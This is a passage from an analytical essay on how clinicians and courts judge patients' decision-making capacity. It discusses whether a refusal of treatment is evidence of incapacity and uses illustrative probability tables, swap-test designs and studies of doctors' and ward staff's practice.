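Advance planning raises a different difficulty. Mr Blythe, the financial adviser whom Banner and Szmukler describe, might recover from his mania and sign a directive asking for hospital treatment the next time he starts telephoning clients at night. The Committee favours such directives and would let him choose when one takes effect, without any finding of incapacity. But he will probably refuse to go to hospital when that time comes, and his doctors will have to either override his present wishes or make the directive useless by following them. Scholten and Gather conclude that directives would work only for people who are unconscious. The Committee's wording may allow more than that, but it includes no rule for choosing between Mr Blythe's earlier and present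 wishes.

Somebody has to decide what a person's will is, and Ruck Keene and colleagues expect people to disagree about that as they now disagree about capacity. The losing side could call the result just as arbitrary. The interpreter would also face Banner's problem, because deciding that Mr Blythe's real will is the one he expressed when well means judging which of his values are his own.

Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, who developed a Canadian model of supported decision-making, require that at least one person who knows the individual can reasonably see in the individual's actions a will or intention consistent with who they are. This threshold is much lower than being able to understand and weigh information, but it is still a test, and someone who has outlived all their friends could fail it regardless of their mental abilities.

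Not everyone the Committee speaks for agrees with it. Anne Plumb, who identifies as a survivor of the mental health system, rejects the premise that everyone can always express their wishes if they have support. Gerald Neuman, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, thinks the disability committee's absolutism endangers many people with moderate or severe dementia.

The research that Scholten and Gather cite does not clearly favour either side. Substitute decision-makers predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about 68% of the time. That supports the Committee's distrust of them, though the same people would often have to supply the "best interpretation". In another study, 83% of patients who had been treated against their wishes while they lacked capacity later approved of the treatment, but some of them may have been judging by how well it turned out.

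Scholten and Gather would keep the test but put support before it. Staff would use plain language, give a patient time to settle after admission and cut back sedating drugs where possible. Someone else would decide for her only if she still could not, and would receive help in working out what she would have wanted. Ryan (2019), in *The test for decision-making capacity in common law countries*, similarly reads Article 12 as a duty on assessors to help people attain capacity. This reading is much milder than the Committee's and more persuasive, because the test then shows whether the support has worked.

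### Weighing harm openly

In *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021) report that some writers have a very different response to the vagueness of capacity tests, which is to have clinicians overlook capacity in borderline cases and weigh the risks and benefits of forced treatment. They cite Zhong, Sisti and Karlawish's *A pragmatist's guide to the assessment of decision-making capacity* (2019), but its proposal is narrower than this description suggests.

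Zhong and colleagues imagine a patient with bipolar disorder and a serious infection who wants to leave hospital instead of having intravenous antibiotics. The patient knows the risks but expects to avoid them, having escaped worse. The patient sleeps five hours a night and speaks rapidly, which suggests that mania may be starting. Doctors could reasonably disagree about this patient's capacity, so Zhong and colleagues ask whether the team would use force if the patient lacked it. Force might mean restraints, detention and constant observation, and restraint can cause injury or death. If the patient is stable and could take tablets at home, the team will probably not use force, and the patient will go home with or without capacity. If the patient has sepsis and may die within days, the team may be willing to use force, and it must then still decide whether the patient has capacity.

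The proposal therefore lets doctors skip a capacity assessment only when they think the result would make no difference, but it may still make one. Under English law, doctors must act in the best interests of a patient who lacks capacity, which might mean arranging for someone to check that the patient takes the tablets. Zhong and colleagues also expect some patients to give in once they face the possibility of force. A patient whose capacity nobody has yet established, but who does have it, would then be yielding to a threat that the doctors had no right to carry out.

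Culver and Gert go much further and would openly override "seriously irrational" refusals by competent patients. One of their cases is a depressed man who refuses ECT out of fear alone. He wants to live, accepts that the treatment would probably cure him, and knows that he has a 20 to 30% risk of dying without it. He even calls his fear stupid. They count him as competent but would not let him die. They would also let an incompetent patient's refusal stand if it were rational or only mildly irrational, unless it clearly resulted from the incompetence. Doctors would also have to weigh the harm of compulsion. The table compares how three approaches would handle the same patients.

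| Patient | Mental Capacity Act | UN Committee | Culver and Gert |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would rather die than lose her gangrenous leg | Her refusal stands | Her refusal stands | Her refusal stands if a significant group of competent people would accept her reason |
| She thinks her gangrenous foot is only bruised | She lacks capacity, so others act in her best interests | Her refusal stands, after support | Others may override it |
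| He wants to live but is too frightened to accept ECT | He may lack capacity, if fear stops him weighing the facts | His refusal stands, after support | Doctors may override it, although he is competent |
| She is confused and refuses a treatment of slight benefit | Others act in her best interests | Her refusal stands, after support | Her refusal stands unless it clearly comes from her confusion |

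Culver and Gert's rule does not mention disability, so it avoids part of the Committee's complaint. The Committee would still reject it because it is an outcome approach, and doctors would probably use it mostly against people with depression.

Ms C's case shows what patients would lose. The hospital had to prove that she was unable to use or weigh the information, whatever anyone thought of her reasons, and it failed. Under Culver and Gert's rule, the judge would have had to decide whether any significant group of competent people would accept her reasons for giving up a good chance of recovery. A Jehovah's Witness can point to a large church, but a person with a private conviction may have no such group, and the unwise-decision rule matters most to people like that. Ms C's refusal might still have been upheld because of the prospect of repeated sedation, but her freedom to refuse would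 then have depended on how difficult it was to treat her.

Culver and Gert are right that a patient can contest a stated judgment about harm more easily than one that a doctor has disguised as a finding about abilities. In *Rivers v. Katz* (1986), New York's highest court defined competence as the capacity to comprehend the consequences of a decision, then approved a list of factors that included the absence of any "interfering pathologic motivational pressure". Culver and Gert object that a doctor who disliked a refusal could nearly always find such a pressure. But courts can require assessors to explain their findings in detail without giving up the rule that protects unwise choices.

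### What states have done

Most lawmakers have kept the functional test. Ruck Keene and colleagues report that the German Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights have adhered to it. Boyle cites a review which found that every law reform body in the English-speaking world that considered the Committee's reading declined to adopt it. Kane and colleagues list statutes with criteria like England's in Singapore (2008), Tasmania (2013), Victoria (2014), Ireland (2015), Northern Ireland (2016) and New Zealand (2017). All are later than the Convention, and the last three are later than the General Comment.

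The Committee may have softened its position. It later recommended that Australia adopt a framework for supported decision-making that the Australian Law Reform Commission had proposed in 2014. The Law Reform Commission held that a functional test need not discriminate if support comes first and anyone appointed to decide protects the person's human rights. Ruck Keene and colleagues take the recommendation as a sign that the Committee's original position was untenable. But the recommendation is weak evidence of a retreat, because the Committee has not publicly repudiated the General Comment.

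International guidance has moved away from capacity tests. According to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation* (2026), the World Health Organization accepted in 2006 that a person found to lack mental capacity could lose some legal capacity, but its 2023 guidance presumes that everyone has legal capacity. Australia's Royal Commission on the abuse and neglect of disabled people has also rejected capacity-based models because they offer support only "up to a point". These are recommendations, and England's functional test was still in force in 2025. *Mental health acts and out-of-hospital care* (2026) reports that most mental health legislation still uses a functional definition of capacity.

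*Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) discusses a compromise suggested by the legal scholar Peter Bartlett, in which a finding of incapacity would bring in someone to act as the person's agent. Bartlett concedes that this is inconsistent with the Committee's reading of the Convention but thinks it could be within the Convention's spirit. Harding and Taşcıoğlu's work on the English Act gives a reason to doubt the compromise. They argue that assessing capacity one decision at a time makes it easier for others to take over the more complex decisions. A woman with an intellectual disability might then get help choosing how to spend her day but have no say over where she lives.

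## When a choice is evidence about the person's reasoning

Most countries have kept the functional test, so their assessors still have to decide how to treat a surprising choice. They can treat it as a reason to assess the patient, as evidence in the assessment, or as the basis for the conclusion. Suppose a woman refuses a safe operation that would cure her. Her doctor may take the refusal as a reason to ask how she reached it. If her answers leave him unsure, he may count the refusal as a further sign that something is wrong with her reasoning. Or he may decide that nobody with capacity would refuse, in which case her answers make no difference.

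Supporters of the process rule agree that the choice itself should not decide whether a person has capacity, and nearly all of them accept it as a reason to assess. They first disagree over whether the choice can also be evidence about the person's reasoning. MacDonald gave the outcome no role in Ms C's case, while Lord Donaldson in *Re T* let an unusual choice tip the balance when there were other reasons to doubt capacity. The Court of Appeal (1997) took a similar view in *Re MB*, about a woman who agreed to a caesarean but panicked at the needle. It defined an irrational decision as one that offends so badly against logic or common morality that no sensible person who had thought the question over could have made it. The court held that such a decision does not amount to incompetence but may be evidence of it.

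Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022) go further in *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*. They argue that assessors should sometimes find a person incapable because the person's choice would seriously harm them. The table compares this view with the others.

| View | Reason to assess | Evidence in the assessment | Ground of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee | No, though perhaps a reason to offer support | No | No |
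| Strict process view | Yes | No | No |
| President's Commission | Yes | Yes, where the choice departs from the person's own values | No |
| *Re T* and *Re MB* | Yes | Yes, alongside other reasons for doubt | No |
| Sliding scale | Yes | A dangerous choice raises the ability or proof required | No, unless the bar is out of reach |
| Pickering and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
| Outcome test | Not needed | Not needed | Always |

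### From evidence to verdict

An assessor can move from one use to another without noticing. In the *Rochdale* case of 1996, which the Court of Appeal reviewed in *Re MB*, a woman in labour refused a caesarean, saying she had had one before and would rather die than have another. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent but wanted to operate within the hour, which left no time for a psychiatrist to see her. The judge held that a patient in labour who seemed to accept "the inevitability of her own death" could not properly weigh even a trivial decision. He described this as a failure to weigh information, but apart from the pain and stress of labour, which most women in the maternity ward shared, the only evidence of it was her choice. The Court of Appeal doubted that he had the evidence to contradict the obstetrician. The woman had already changed her mind and agreed to the operation.

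The same thing can happen in written guidance. In *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for American family doctors, Barstow, Shahan and Roberts (2018) write that patients do not have to make the "right" choice. Their first worked case is an 88-year-old woman who lives alone and comes to hospital after a fall, with a very low sodium level. On the third day she feels better and wants to go home, but she cannot get out of bed without help and refuses a transfer to a rehabilitation facility. Barstow and colleagues conclude that she does not realise that going home will lead to harm, that she seems to lack capacity, and that a formal assessment will probably confirm this.

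Nobody in the case asks her what she expects to happen at home. She may believe that she will be walking by Friday, or she may know that she will probably fall again and prefer that to an institution. The guide infers from her choice that she does not appreciate the danger. Her sodium level and her weakness are good reasons to question her, and a formal assessment might well find that she lacks capacity, but a doctor who expects that result is likely to interpret her answers as confirming it.

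Pickering and colleagues would openly let the outcome of a choice count in judging capacity. They argue that in some cases no assessor could find incapacity without considering the outcome. They call MacDonald's position "internalism" and think it misrepresents how people make decisions. Pickering and Newton-Howes can consistently reject the sliding scale as well, because they object to letting danger set how much ability a patient needs. They would instead count the harm directly against the patient's competence.

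Schantz and Fox, in *The Nature of Harm*, reply that an assessor who relies on harm has to know what harm is, and that the leading theories disagree about Ms C:

- For Joel Feinberg, something harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Refusing dialysis arguably harmed Ms C.
- For Seana Shiffrin, harm is a mismatch between a person's state and what she wills. Ms C wanted to refuse and accepted what would follow, so her refusal did not harm her.
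- For James Woodward, harm is the violation of a right or the breach of an obligation. Forced dialysis might harm Ms C by overriding her, and death might harm her because her doctors owed her care. Every option would then count against her competence.

This objection is weaker than it seems. Judges regularly award damages for harm without a settled theory of it, and most people would call an avoidable death a harm. But the disagreement between Feinberg and Shiffrin matters here, because whether Ms C's death was bad for her depends partly on whether the wish to die was really hers. The assessment is supposed to find that out, so an assessor who starts from the harm has already assumed part of the answer.

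An assessor can also use harm more simply, by treating a harmful choice as evidence of incapacity and weighing it with everything else. This works if people who lack capacity make harmful choices more often than other people do, and the weight the choice deserves depends partly on how much more often.

### How much a refusal proves

In *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (*JAMA*, 2011), Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson reviewed 43 prospective studies of adults without severe mental illness. They estimated that 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, with a plausible range of 18 to 35%, compared with 2.8% of healthy elderly people.

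Suppose doctors recommend a treatment to each of 1,000 such inpatients. At 26%, 260 lack capacity and 740 have it. Suppose also that 20% of the incapable patients and 5% of the capable ones refuse, and that a doctor interviews everyone who refuses. In the interview, 90% of capable patients pass, as do 10% of incapable patients. Only the 26% comes from research, and the other rates are illustrative.

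| Group | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Chance of incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 260 | 740 | 26% |
| Accept treatment | 208 | 703 | 23% |
| Refuse treatment | 52 | 37 | 58% |
| Refuse, then fail the interview | 47 | 4 | 93% |
| Refuse, then pass the interview | 5 | 33 | 14% |

A refusal more than doubles the chance that a patient lacks capacity, which is a good reason to interview her but a poor reason to override her. A hospital that treated every refusal as proof of incapacity would override 37 capable patients along with the 52 incapable ones. Once she has passed the interview, her chance of lacking capacity is about 14%, which is lower than that of a patient who accepted treatment and was never interviewed.

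The refusal still counts for something after the interview. A patient who accepted treatment and then passed would have about a 3% chance of lacking capacity, against 14% for the one who refused. Under a rule that requires incapacity to be more likely than not, both keep the right to decide. A patient who fails will probably lose it whichever choice she made, since the chance of incapacity is 93% if she refused and 73% if she accepted. (Under the threshold formula with *H* at 9 and *A* at 1, however, the patient who refused and passed would still lose, because her doctor is 86% sure of her capacity and needs to be 90% sure.)

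In this example, the choice changes the verdict only when the doctor learns very little from the interview. If he learns nothing, the chance of incapacity stays at 58% for the patient who refused and 23% for the one who accepted, so the refusal decides the matter. Lord Donaldson thought a choice might tip the balance in this kind of case. Even then, about two in five of the patients the doctor overrode would have capacity, so he would do better to ask more questions if there is time.

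Real interviews are less accurate than the one in the example. Sessums and colleagues recommend the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, a free structured interview. Incapable patients pass it about a fifth as often as capable ones (a likelihood ratio of 0.21), compared with a ninth as often in the example. A patient who refused and then passed it would have about a 23% chance of lacking capacity. The ratio estimated from the studies is somewhat uncertain, so the chance could be anywhere from about 13% to 37%, but even at 37% she would probably have capacity.

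The arithmetic also assumes that the result of the interview depends on the patient's abilities and not on her choice. A doctor who knows that she refused may judge her reasons weaker than the same reasons from a patient who agreed. He then counts the refusal twice, first in the suspicion he brings to the interview and again when he judges her answers. If this made him pass only 60% of capable patients who refuse, about a quarter of those who failed would have capacity, up from 7%.

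### When an odd choice tells the assessor something

In the example, refusal is evidence of incapacity only because incapable patients refuse four times as often as capable ones. If both groups refused at the same rate, a refusal would leave the chance of incapacity at 26%, however foolish it looked. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people make the choice when they lack capacity, and this varies a great deal among unwise choices.

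The UK Government's *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* illustrates the unwise-decision rule with Mr Garvey, a 40-year-old man with a history of mental health problems who decides to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and travel around Scotland. Many people with no such history spend their savings on camper vans, so the purchase is very weak evidence about his reasoning, even if his relatives think it rash.

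For some groups, accepting a treatment is evidence of incapacity, the reverse of the usual inference. Suppose that 95% of Jehovah's Witnesses with capacity refuse blood transfusions, as do 80% of those without it. (These figures are also invented.) A refusal would then lower the probability of incapacity slightly, from 26% to 23%, while an acceptance would raise it to 58%. The doctor should therefore question the Witness who accepts, but doctors who judge how unusual a choice is by what most patients do will question the one who refuses.

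A choice that departs from the person's own past behaviour is better evidence about their reasoning than one that departs from what others do. 39 Essex Chambers' *D v R (Deputy of S) & S* (2010), a note by a set of London barristers, describes how Mr S gave more than £500,000 to a former secretary at his solicitors' firm. His daughter sued in his name to recover the money, and he wanted to drop the case. Mr Justice Henderson held that a decision's foolishness cannot by itself prove incapacity but is relevant, particularly where the decision contrasts sharply with how the person behaved when nobody doubted his capacity. The judge found that Mr S lacked capacity because he could not understand, retain or weigh what the claim was about.

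The barristers comment that a court respecting the Act can give very little weight to the unwisdom of a decision. That seems right, but a departure from the person's past behaviour is a different kind of evidence from unwisdom. If a man who has always been careful with money suddenly gives away half a million pounds, his family has reason to worry, even though a lifelong philanthropist could make the same gift without surprising anyone. Comparison with the past helped Ms C, whose refusal was consistent with how she had always lived.

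Choices can also be evidence of capacity. In *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co* (2002), a Court of Appeal case, the claimant had suffered a serious head injury in a motorcycle accident at 17 and settled his claim for £76,000 seven years later. He then tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that he had lacked capacity to agree to it. The trial judge read years of his diaries and letters, which showed that he had bought a house, arranged his own bridging loan, managed a bank account and known when to ask for advice. Lord Justice Kennedy agreed that the question was capacity and not outcomes, but added that outcomes "can often cast a flood of light on capacity".

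The claimant's lawyers objected that he had made those decisions with close support from his parents, and a sensible decision is indeed weaker evidence of capacity if somebody else may have made it. They also pointed to his odd conduct, such as losing the replacement valve for a pressure cooker and overfilling his freezer with vegan sausages. Kennedy answered that such things also happen to people without the claimant's injuries. He was applying the same principle as the arithmetic, that an event about as common among capable people as among incapable ones does not help to tell them apart.

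People who suspect that someone lacks capacity can mistake ordinary behaviour for confirmation. Law Journals' *Crafer v Jesshope* summarises a dispute over a lasting power of attorney, a document by which someone appoints others to decide for them if they lose capacity. Mrs Jesshope reacted badly when relatives ignored or overrode her wishes, and they took her reaction as ever stronger evidence that she lacked capacity. The court found it entirely rational, given how much she valued the company of someone called Graham. People with capacity are at least as likely as people without it to be angry when others treat them as though they lack it, so her anger should not have made the relatives any more confident that she lacked capacity.

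### Patients who accept treatment

If the hospital in the example interviews only patients who refuse treatment, it interviews 89 people, including 52 of the 260 who lack capacity. The other 208, or four in five, accept treatment, so the hospital doesn't interview them.

In practice, doctors miss many patients who lack capacity. Sessums and colleagues found that clinicians recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it, with a plausible range of 30 to 53%. When clinicians did find incapacity, they were usually right. At the rates in the review, among 1,000 patients of whom 260 lacked capacity, they would identify about 109 of the 260 and wrongly judge about 39 of the other 740 to be incapable. Barstow and colleagues, who note that the 42% rests on eight studies, say it is unclear whether doctors fail to see incapacity or are reluctant to diagnose it. The studies also scored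 doctors against formal evaluations, which, if Banner is right, themselves depend on norms.

Doctors probably miss some of these cases because the patients are compliant. According to *Decisions, decisions* (2019), an article in Today's Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, doctors usually think about capacity only when a patient has something like delirium, severe dementia or a breathing tube, although the quarter of inpatients who lack capacity include "pleasant, cooperative patients".

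If the hospital interviewed all 1,000 patients, it would find about 187 more who lack capacity, but it would also wrongly fail about 70 capable patients who had agreed with their doctors. *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* points out that an assessment casts doubt on patients and interrupts their ability to act on their wishes, even if it finds that they have capacity. The President's Commission considered a system in which every patient facing a significant decision would have a thorough evaluation. It thought this would undoubtedly produce better decisions for some patients, at a substantial cost to the health service.

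The Commission still preferred the existing practice because a substitute would rarely choose differently, except when the substitute was strongly committed to values that the patient had expressed earlier and that differed from those guiding the doctor. Suppose the 75-year-old woman with the gangrenous foot has always dreaded mutilation more than death, but one morning she is too confused to follow the discussion and agrees to the amputation. A daughter who knew her mother's views would refuse on her behalf, but nobody will ask the daughter, because the patient has said yes. Patients like her lose most when only a refusal prompts an assessment.

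A hospital can identify some patients who may lack capacity without interviewing everyone. Barstow and colleagues advise a closer look when a patient's mental state changes abruptly or when a patient readily agrees to a risky or invasive procedure without considering the risks. Neither sign requires the patient to disagree with the doctor. A surgeon who questioned every patient before a dangerous operation would question a confused patient whether she accepted or refused it.

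Interviewing only patients who refuse also distorts what doctors learn from experience. If a doctor works this way, every incapable patient she has identified will have refused treatment. She may conclude that refusal is a strong sign of incapacity, but she would see the same pattern even if incapable patients refused no more often than anyone else. To discover her mistake, she would have to assess some patients who agree.

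### The swap test

An assessor may believe that he uses a refusal only as evidence about the patient's reasoning, and a colleague may find nothing wrong in his notes. Researchers can check with a swap test, in which they show two groups of assessors the same account of a patient's reasoning with different final choices and compare the groups' verdicts on capacity.

The patient could be Joe, who needs a simple, safe operation to remove an early cancer. In both versions of the write-up, he describes the operation correctly, says the cancer will probably kill him if he leaves it, and mentions that he hates hospitals and that his daughter is getting married in the spring. He accepts the operation in one version and refuses it in the other. The write-up has to include reasons on both sides because, if he talked only about wanting to see the wedding, a refusal would not follow from what he had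 said, and the assessors would be right to rate his capacity lower.

Culver and Gert made this kind of swap in a thought experiment about a depressed man. Mrs Candura came close to being a real case when she changed her answer from one day to the next. But a real patient's condition can change along with the answer, whereas in a written case it stays the same.

A single swap is ambiguous because Joe's refusal both goes against medical advice and puts him in more danger. If assessors doubt him more when he refuses, a defender of the sliding scale can say that they are responding to the danger. A two-by-two version separates these influences by varying risk and agreement with medical advice independently. The table gives the percentage of assessors who might find Joe capable under four different approaches, if his reasoning were equally good each time. Both the design and the numbers are invented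 for this argument.

| Joe's choice | Strict process view | Scale based on risk alone | Outcome test | Scale that compares the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a cream for a mild rash | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Declines the cream | 80 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Accepts a recommended operation that kills one patient in five | 80 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Refuses a safe operation and will probably die | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

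If only risk lowers the figures, the assessors are using a sliding scale. If only disagreement lowers them, even when Joe declines a cream he hardly needs, the assessors are using an outcome test, whatever standard they record in their notes.

The last column is harder to interpret. Buchanan and Brock compare the patient's choice with the alternatives, so they would ask little of a patient who accepts a dangerous operation that is the best option. Their scale demands more only when a choice is both dangerous and against advice. Assessors who followed Pickering and colleagues and judged patients incapable for making seriously harmful choices would produce the same results in this column. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by improving Joe's answers until nobody could fault them. If the assessors who doubted him are using a sliding scale, some of them should now accept his refusal.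 If none do, they are judging the choice.

Researchers could also isolate the effect of disagreeing with a doctor more cleanly by changing only what Joe's doctor recommends and keeping the operation, the odds and Joe's decision the same. The danger to Joe would not change between the two versions. His disagreement might still be weak evidence about his reasoning, since a patient who ignores an expert's advice may not have understood the reasons for it.

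Unless one holds the strict view, an assessor may legitimately judge the versions somewhat differently. In the example of the 1,000 patients, those who passed the interview had a 14% chance of lacking capacity if they had refused and 3% if they had accepted, so an assessor could reasonably be slightly less sure that a patient who refuses has capacity. But the choice should not reverse the verdict on someone whose reasoning is clearly good or clearly poor, so the test is most informative with write-ups of such reasoning. With a borderline write-up, a changed verdict may only mean that the assessor let the choice decide a close case.

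A swap test can show how a group of assessors behaves, but it rarely shows why one assessor reached a particular verdict, because anyone who saw both versions would guess the test's purpose. The test also fixes the questions in advance, whereas on a ward the patient's choice affects whether anyone asks questions and how many they ask. Assessors might therefore treat both versions of Joe alike in the test and still never assess the patients who agree with them.

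Treating the two versions equally also does not show that the verdicts are correct. An assessor who found everyone capable would pass every swap test. So would one who used a status test and found every patient with schizophrenia incapable, because Joe's diagnosis would be the same whichever way he chose.

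## What clinicians do when a patient refuses

Most research on real assessors relies on questionnaires or observation of hospital wards, not on swap tests. In the questionnaires, most doctors say they would apply the same standard whether a patient accepts or refuses a treatment, but on the wards, staff seldom ask about capacity until a patient refuses.

### What Swiss doctors say they do

*Medical decision-making capacity* (Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of senior doctors from every specialty in Switzerland. The researchers wrote to 3,500 doctors in 2013 and analysed 763 replies, a response rate of about 22%. Doctors with a special interest in capacity may have been more likely to answer.

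The survey described a cancer patient whose capacity was in doubt. Chemotherapy would give him a 70% chance of stopping the tumour without a recurrence, and without it he would probably die within months. Of the 763 doctors, 510 (67%) would require the same mental abilities whether he accepted or refused, and 242 (32%) would require more if he refused. Yet when asked a general question, 74% had said that the severity of the consequences matters to how they judge capacity. Even among those who called the consequences very relevant, only 41% would require more if he refused. Hermann and colleagues suggest that requiring more for refusal than for consent seemed odder to doctors once they saw it in a particular case.

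In the next case the same man refuses chemotherapy and asks for assisted suicide, which Swiss law permits. To find him capable, 442 doctors would apply the same standard as for the refusal, and 276 would apply a stricter one. In addition, 125 doctors (16%) chose the answer that the doctor "must be personally convinced" that assisted suicide was the best option for him. (The answers add up to more than 763, so some doctors chose more than one.) Those 125 were applying an outcome test, because a man who reasoned perfectly but failed to persuade them would lack capacity. Some of them may have meant only that they would not help him die, which a doctor can decline to do without doubting the patient's capacity. But the question was about what the patient needed to count as capable.

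About a quarter of the doctors (202) said that their own values were rather or very important when they judged capacity. A later analysis by the same team found that doctors who cared more about achievement, power over resources, saving face and not upsetting other people were more likely to raise the standard as the risk rose. Those who cared more about pleasure, keeping to rules and fairness to everyone were more likely to apply the same standard whatever the risk. The researchers claimed only "some significance" for this link, which is based on what doctors said about invented patients. If it holds on the wards, a patient's right to refuse depends partly on the doctor's personal values.

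The researchers also asked which kinds of behaviour would lead doctors to question a patient's capacity.

| What the patient does | Doctors who would question capacity in most or all cases |
|---|---|
| Puts themselves or others at immediate risk | 87% |
| Makes a decision the doctor finds incomprehensible | 82% |
| Keeps changing their mind | 69% |
| Is desperate and agrees at once to every treatment | 64% |
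| Says they do not care about the decision | 63% |
| Leaves every decision to somebody else | 60% |
| Disagrees with the doctor's recommendation | 43% |

Doctors who behaved like this would often question the capacity of patients who agree to treatment. They would look more closely at a desperate patient who says yes to everything than at one who simply disagrees. Researchers who have observed hospital staff, or asked them about their colleagues, describe very different behavior.

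### Going home against advice

*Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014) followed 29 patients on three wards in the north of England in 2008 and 2009. All had dementia or some cognitive impairment, and staff had questioned where they should live after leaving hospital. The researchers sat in on ward rounds and planning meetings, read the notes and held 92 interviews. They concluded that staff were likely to judge that a patient who disagreed with the team lacked capacity.

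A trainee in geriatric medicine told a focus group that the team did not routinely assess patients who were placid and raised no big objection, saying "we only assess their capacity if they don't [agree]". A psychiatric liaison nurse thought assessments should be routine, but said staff carried them out "because we want to make a decision that the person's not going to like".

The verdicts on capacity closely matched where the patients went.

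| Staff's verdict | Went home | Went into care | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had capacity (13 patients) | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lacked capacity (16 patients) | 1 | 14 | 1 |

Staff would produce figures like these if they chose a destination first and then found a verdict to fit it. Careful assessors would also produce them if the patients who could not weigh the dangers of living at home were also the least able to manage there. The individual cases are more informative.

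Mr Collier was 74 and lived alone in a squalid house. He averaged 28 out of 30 on a short test of memory and orientation, the highest score of any patient in the study. He turned down carers and kept putting off a move to sheltered housing. His social worker said he had "quite a good façade" but could not understand what was safe. The team interpreted his resistance as a lack of insight, found that he lacked capacity and sent him to a residential home on the other side of the city. Three months later he said he felt "tricked".

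Mrs MacVicar, who was 76, averaged 22 on the same test. She told her occupational therapist that she was going to stay with her husband, then said he was still at home but she had not seen him lately. One week she was happy about moving to a nursing home, but a few days before the move she thought she was going to her own house. By then the therapist was sure she had lost capacity. A formal assessment found that she had capacity, and she went to the nursing home.

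The test does not measure capacity, so the team may have been right about Mr Collier. But much of the social worker's evidence against him was that he declined or postponed whatever the staff offered. Mrs MacVicar was plainly confused but mostly went along with the plan, and she kept the right to make a decision she may not have understood.

Poole and colleagues chose their cases to cover a range of situations, so their study cannot show how often such things happen. But they cite an earlier study of older inpatients referred to psychiatrists, in which patients who disagreed with the clinical team tended to be the ones found incapable. *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living* (Usher and Stapleton, 2022) reports a similar pattern from eight focus groups held in 2019 with 52 Irish occupational therapists who worked with older people. The therapists said that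 colleagues generally assumed capacity when an older person complied with the plan, but that somebody usually asked for an assessment when the person wanted something the family or professionals opposed.

Ignorance of the law is only part of the explanation. *Homeward bound or bound for a home?* (Emmett, Poole and colleagues, 2013) drew on the same 29 English cases and found that professionals claimed to know the broad legal standards but did not routinely apply them to decisions about discharge. The therapists in Ireland did describe colleagues who misunderstood the rules. Some treated a poor memory test score as proof of incapacity, and others thought a person had capacity either for everything or for nothing.

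### Concern for safety

Family carers in the English study tended to define capacity by safety. One said it meant being able to make a safe decision, which is an outcome test. A nurse who decided how much care patients would need after discharge distinguished capacity from safety. She described a woman who had passed a capacity assessment and was living precariously. The nurse accepted that the woman had capacity at the time but called her choice "very, very unsafe and very unwise".

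Staff planning a discharge worry most about the dangers they can measure. The Irish therapists said colleagues measured the risk of a fall but had no way to measure what a person loses by leaving home for good. They also said staff confused being able to do a task with being able to decide about it. Someone who cannot manage their own medicines may still be able to choose who should manage them.

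The danger also depends on what help is available. One therapist said that a patient who could not get seven hours of care a week at home would instead get round-the-clock care in a nursing home, or 168 hours a week. Another thought that capacity would be questioned less often if home services were better, because there would be fewer risks. Two people with the same abilities and the same wish to go home could therefore be treated differently because only one lives where the health service provides carers, even though the local level of home care is not evidence of either person's capacity.

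### Asking until the answer changes

Doctors can avoid the capacity question by persuading the patient to agree. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, which draws on interviews about particular cases, describes two patients whose families or professionals could not provide the care they needed at home. Their doctors repeatedly told them, or persuaded them, that they needed to move into a nursing home. In a third case, doctors doubted that an older man could look after himself but let him go home under surveillance.

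Persuasion can be honest, such as when a doctor explains the danger again in simpler words. This is support that the Mental Capacity Act requires. The Irish therapists also described deception, such as relatives or staff telling people that they were going into a nursing home for only a few days. One therapist called this "a bare faced lie". If staff obtain agreement this way, it is not valid consent, because the patient does not know what they have agreed to.

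Even after honest persuasion, a patient's agreement can be misleading if staff stop asking at the first yes. Suppose a patient wavers and would agree on three days in ten. If staff ask him once, the chance of a yes is 30%. If they ask on up to five days and stop at the first yes, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, though he may be no more willing than he was at the start. If they stopped at the first no instead, they would almost always record a refusal.

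Repeated assessments can have a similar effect. Suppose an assessment wrongly fails a capable patient one time in ten, and a team keeps reassessing a capable patient who refuses until she fails. The chance that she fails at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Appelbaum's advice to assess a patient at least twice before finding incompetence has the opposite effect. If she must fail both times, the chance of a wrong finding falls to 1%. These figures exaggerate both effects because they treat each attempt as independent, whereas a doctor who misunderstands a patient once may well do so again. The remedy is to reassess patients who consent as readily as those who refuse.

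### Reasons written up afterwards

An assessor who has already decided that a patient must not go home can still write a report that presents this as a judgment of the patient's reasoning. The statutory words "use or weigh" make this easy, because nobody else can observe how the patient weighs information. A detailed record of what the patient said would let a colleague check the conclusion, but the English wards often kept no such record. Only 14 of the 29 patients had a formally recorded assessment of their capacity to decide where to live, and for about a third the notes did not give the final conclusion.

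A completed capacity form may not show how carefully the clinician questioned the patient, as in Mrs Gardiner's case. A consultant entered the decision in question as "To accept residential care" and answered yes to each part of the legal test, adding that Mrs Gardiner was afraid to go back and live alone. Next to the question about using and weighing information, the consultant wrote only "Yes". A psychiatric liaison nurse who saw her separately recorded that she could not retain information and would not have capacity that day. Staff eventually decided that she had capacity, though only just, and she went home.

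Patients often do not know that their capacity is being assessed. Among the Swiss doctors who answered a question about this, about 61% said they never or rarely told patients when they were explicitly assessing capacity. A patient who thinks he is just chatting with the doctor has no reason to explain his thinking, and may lose the right to decide as a result.

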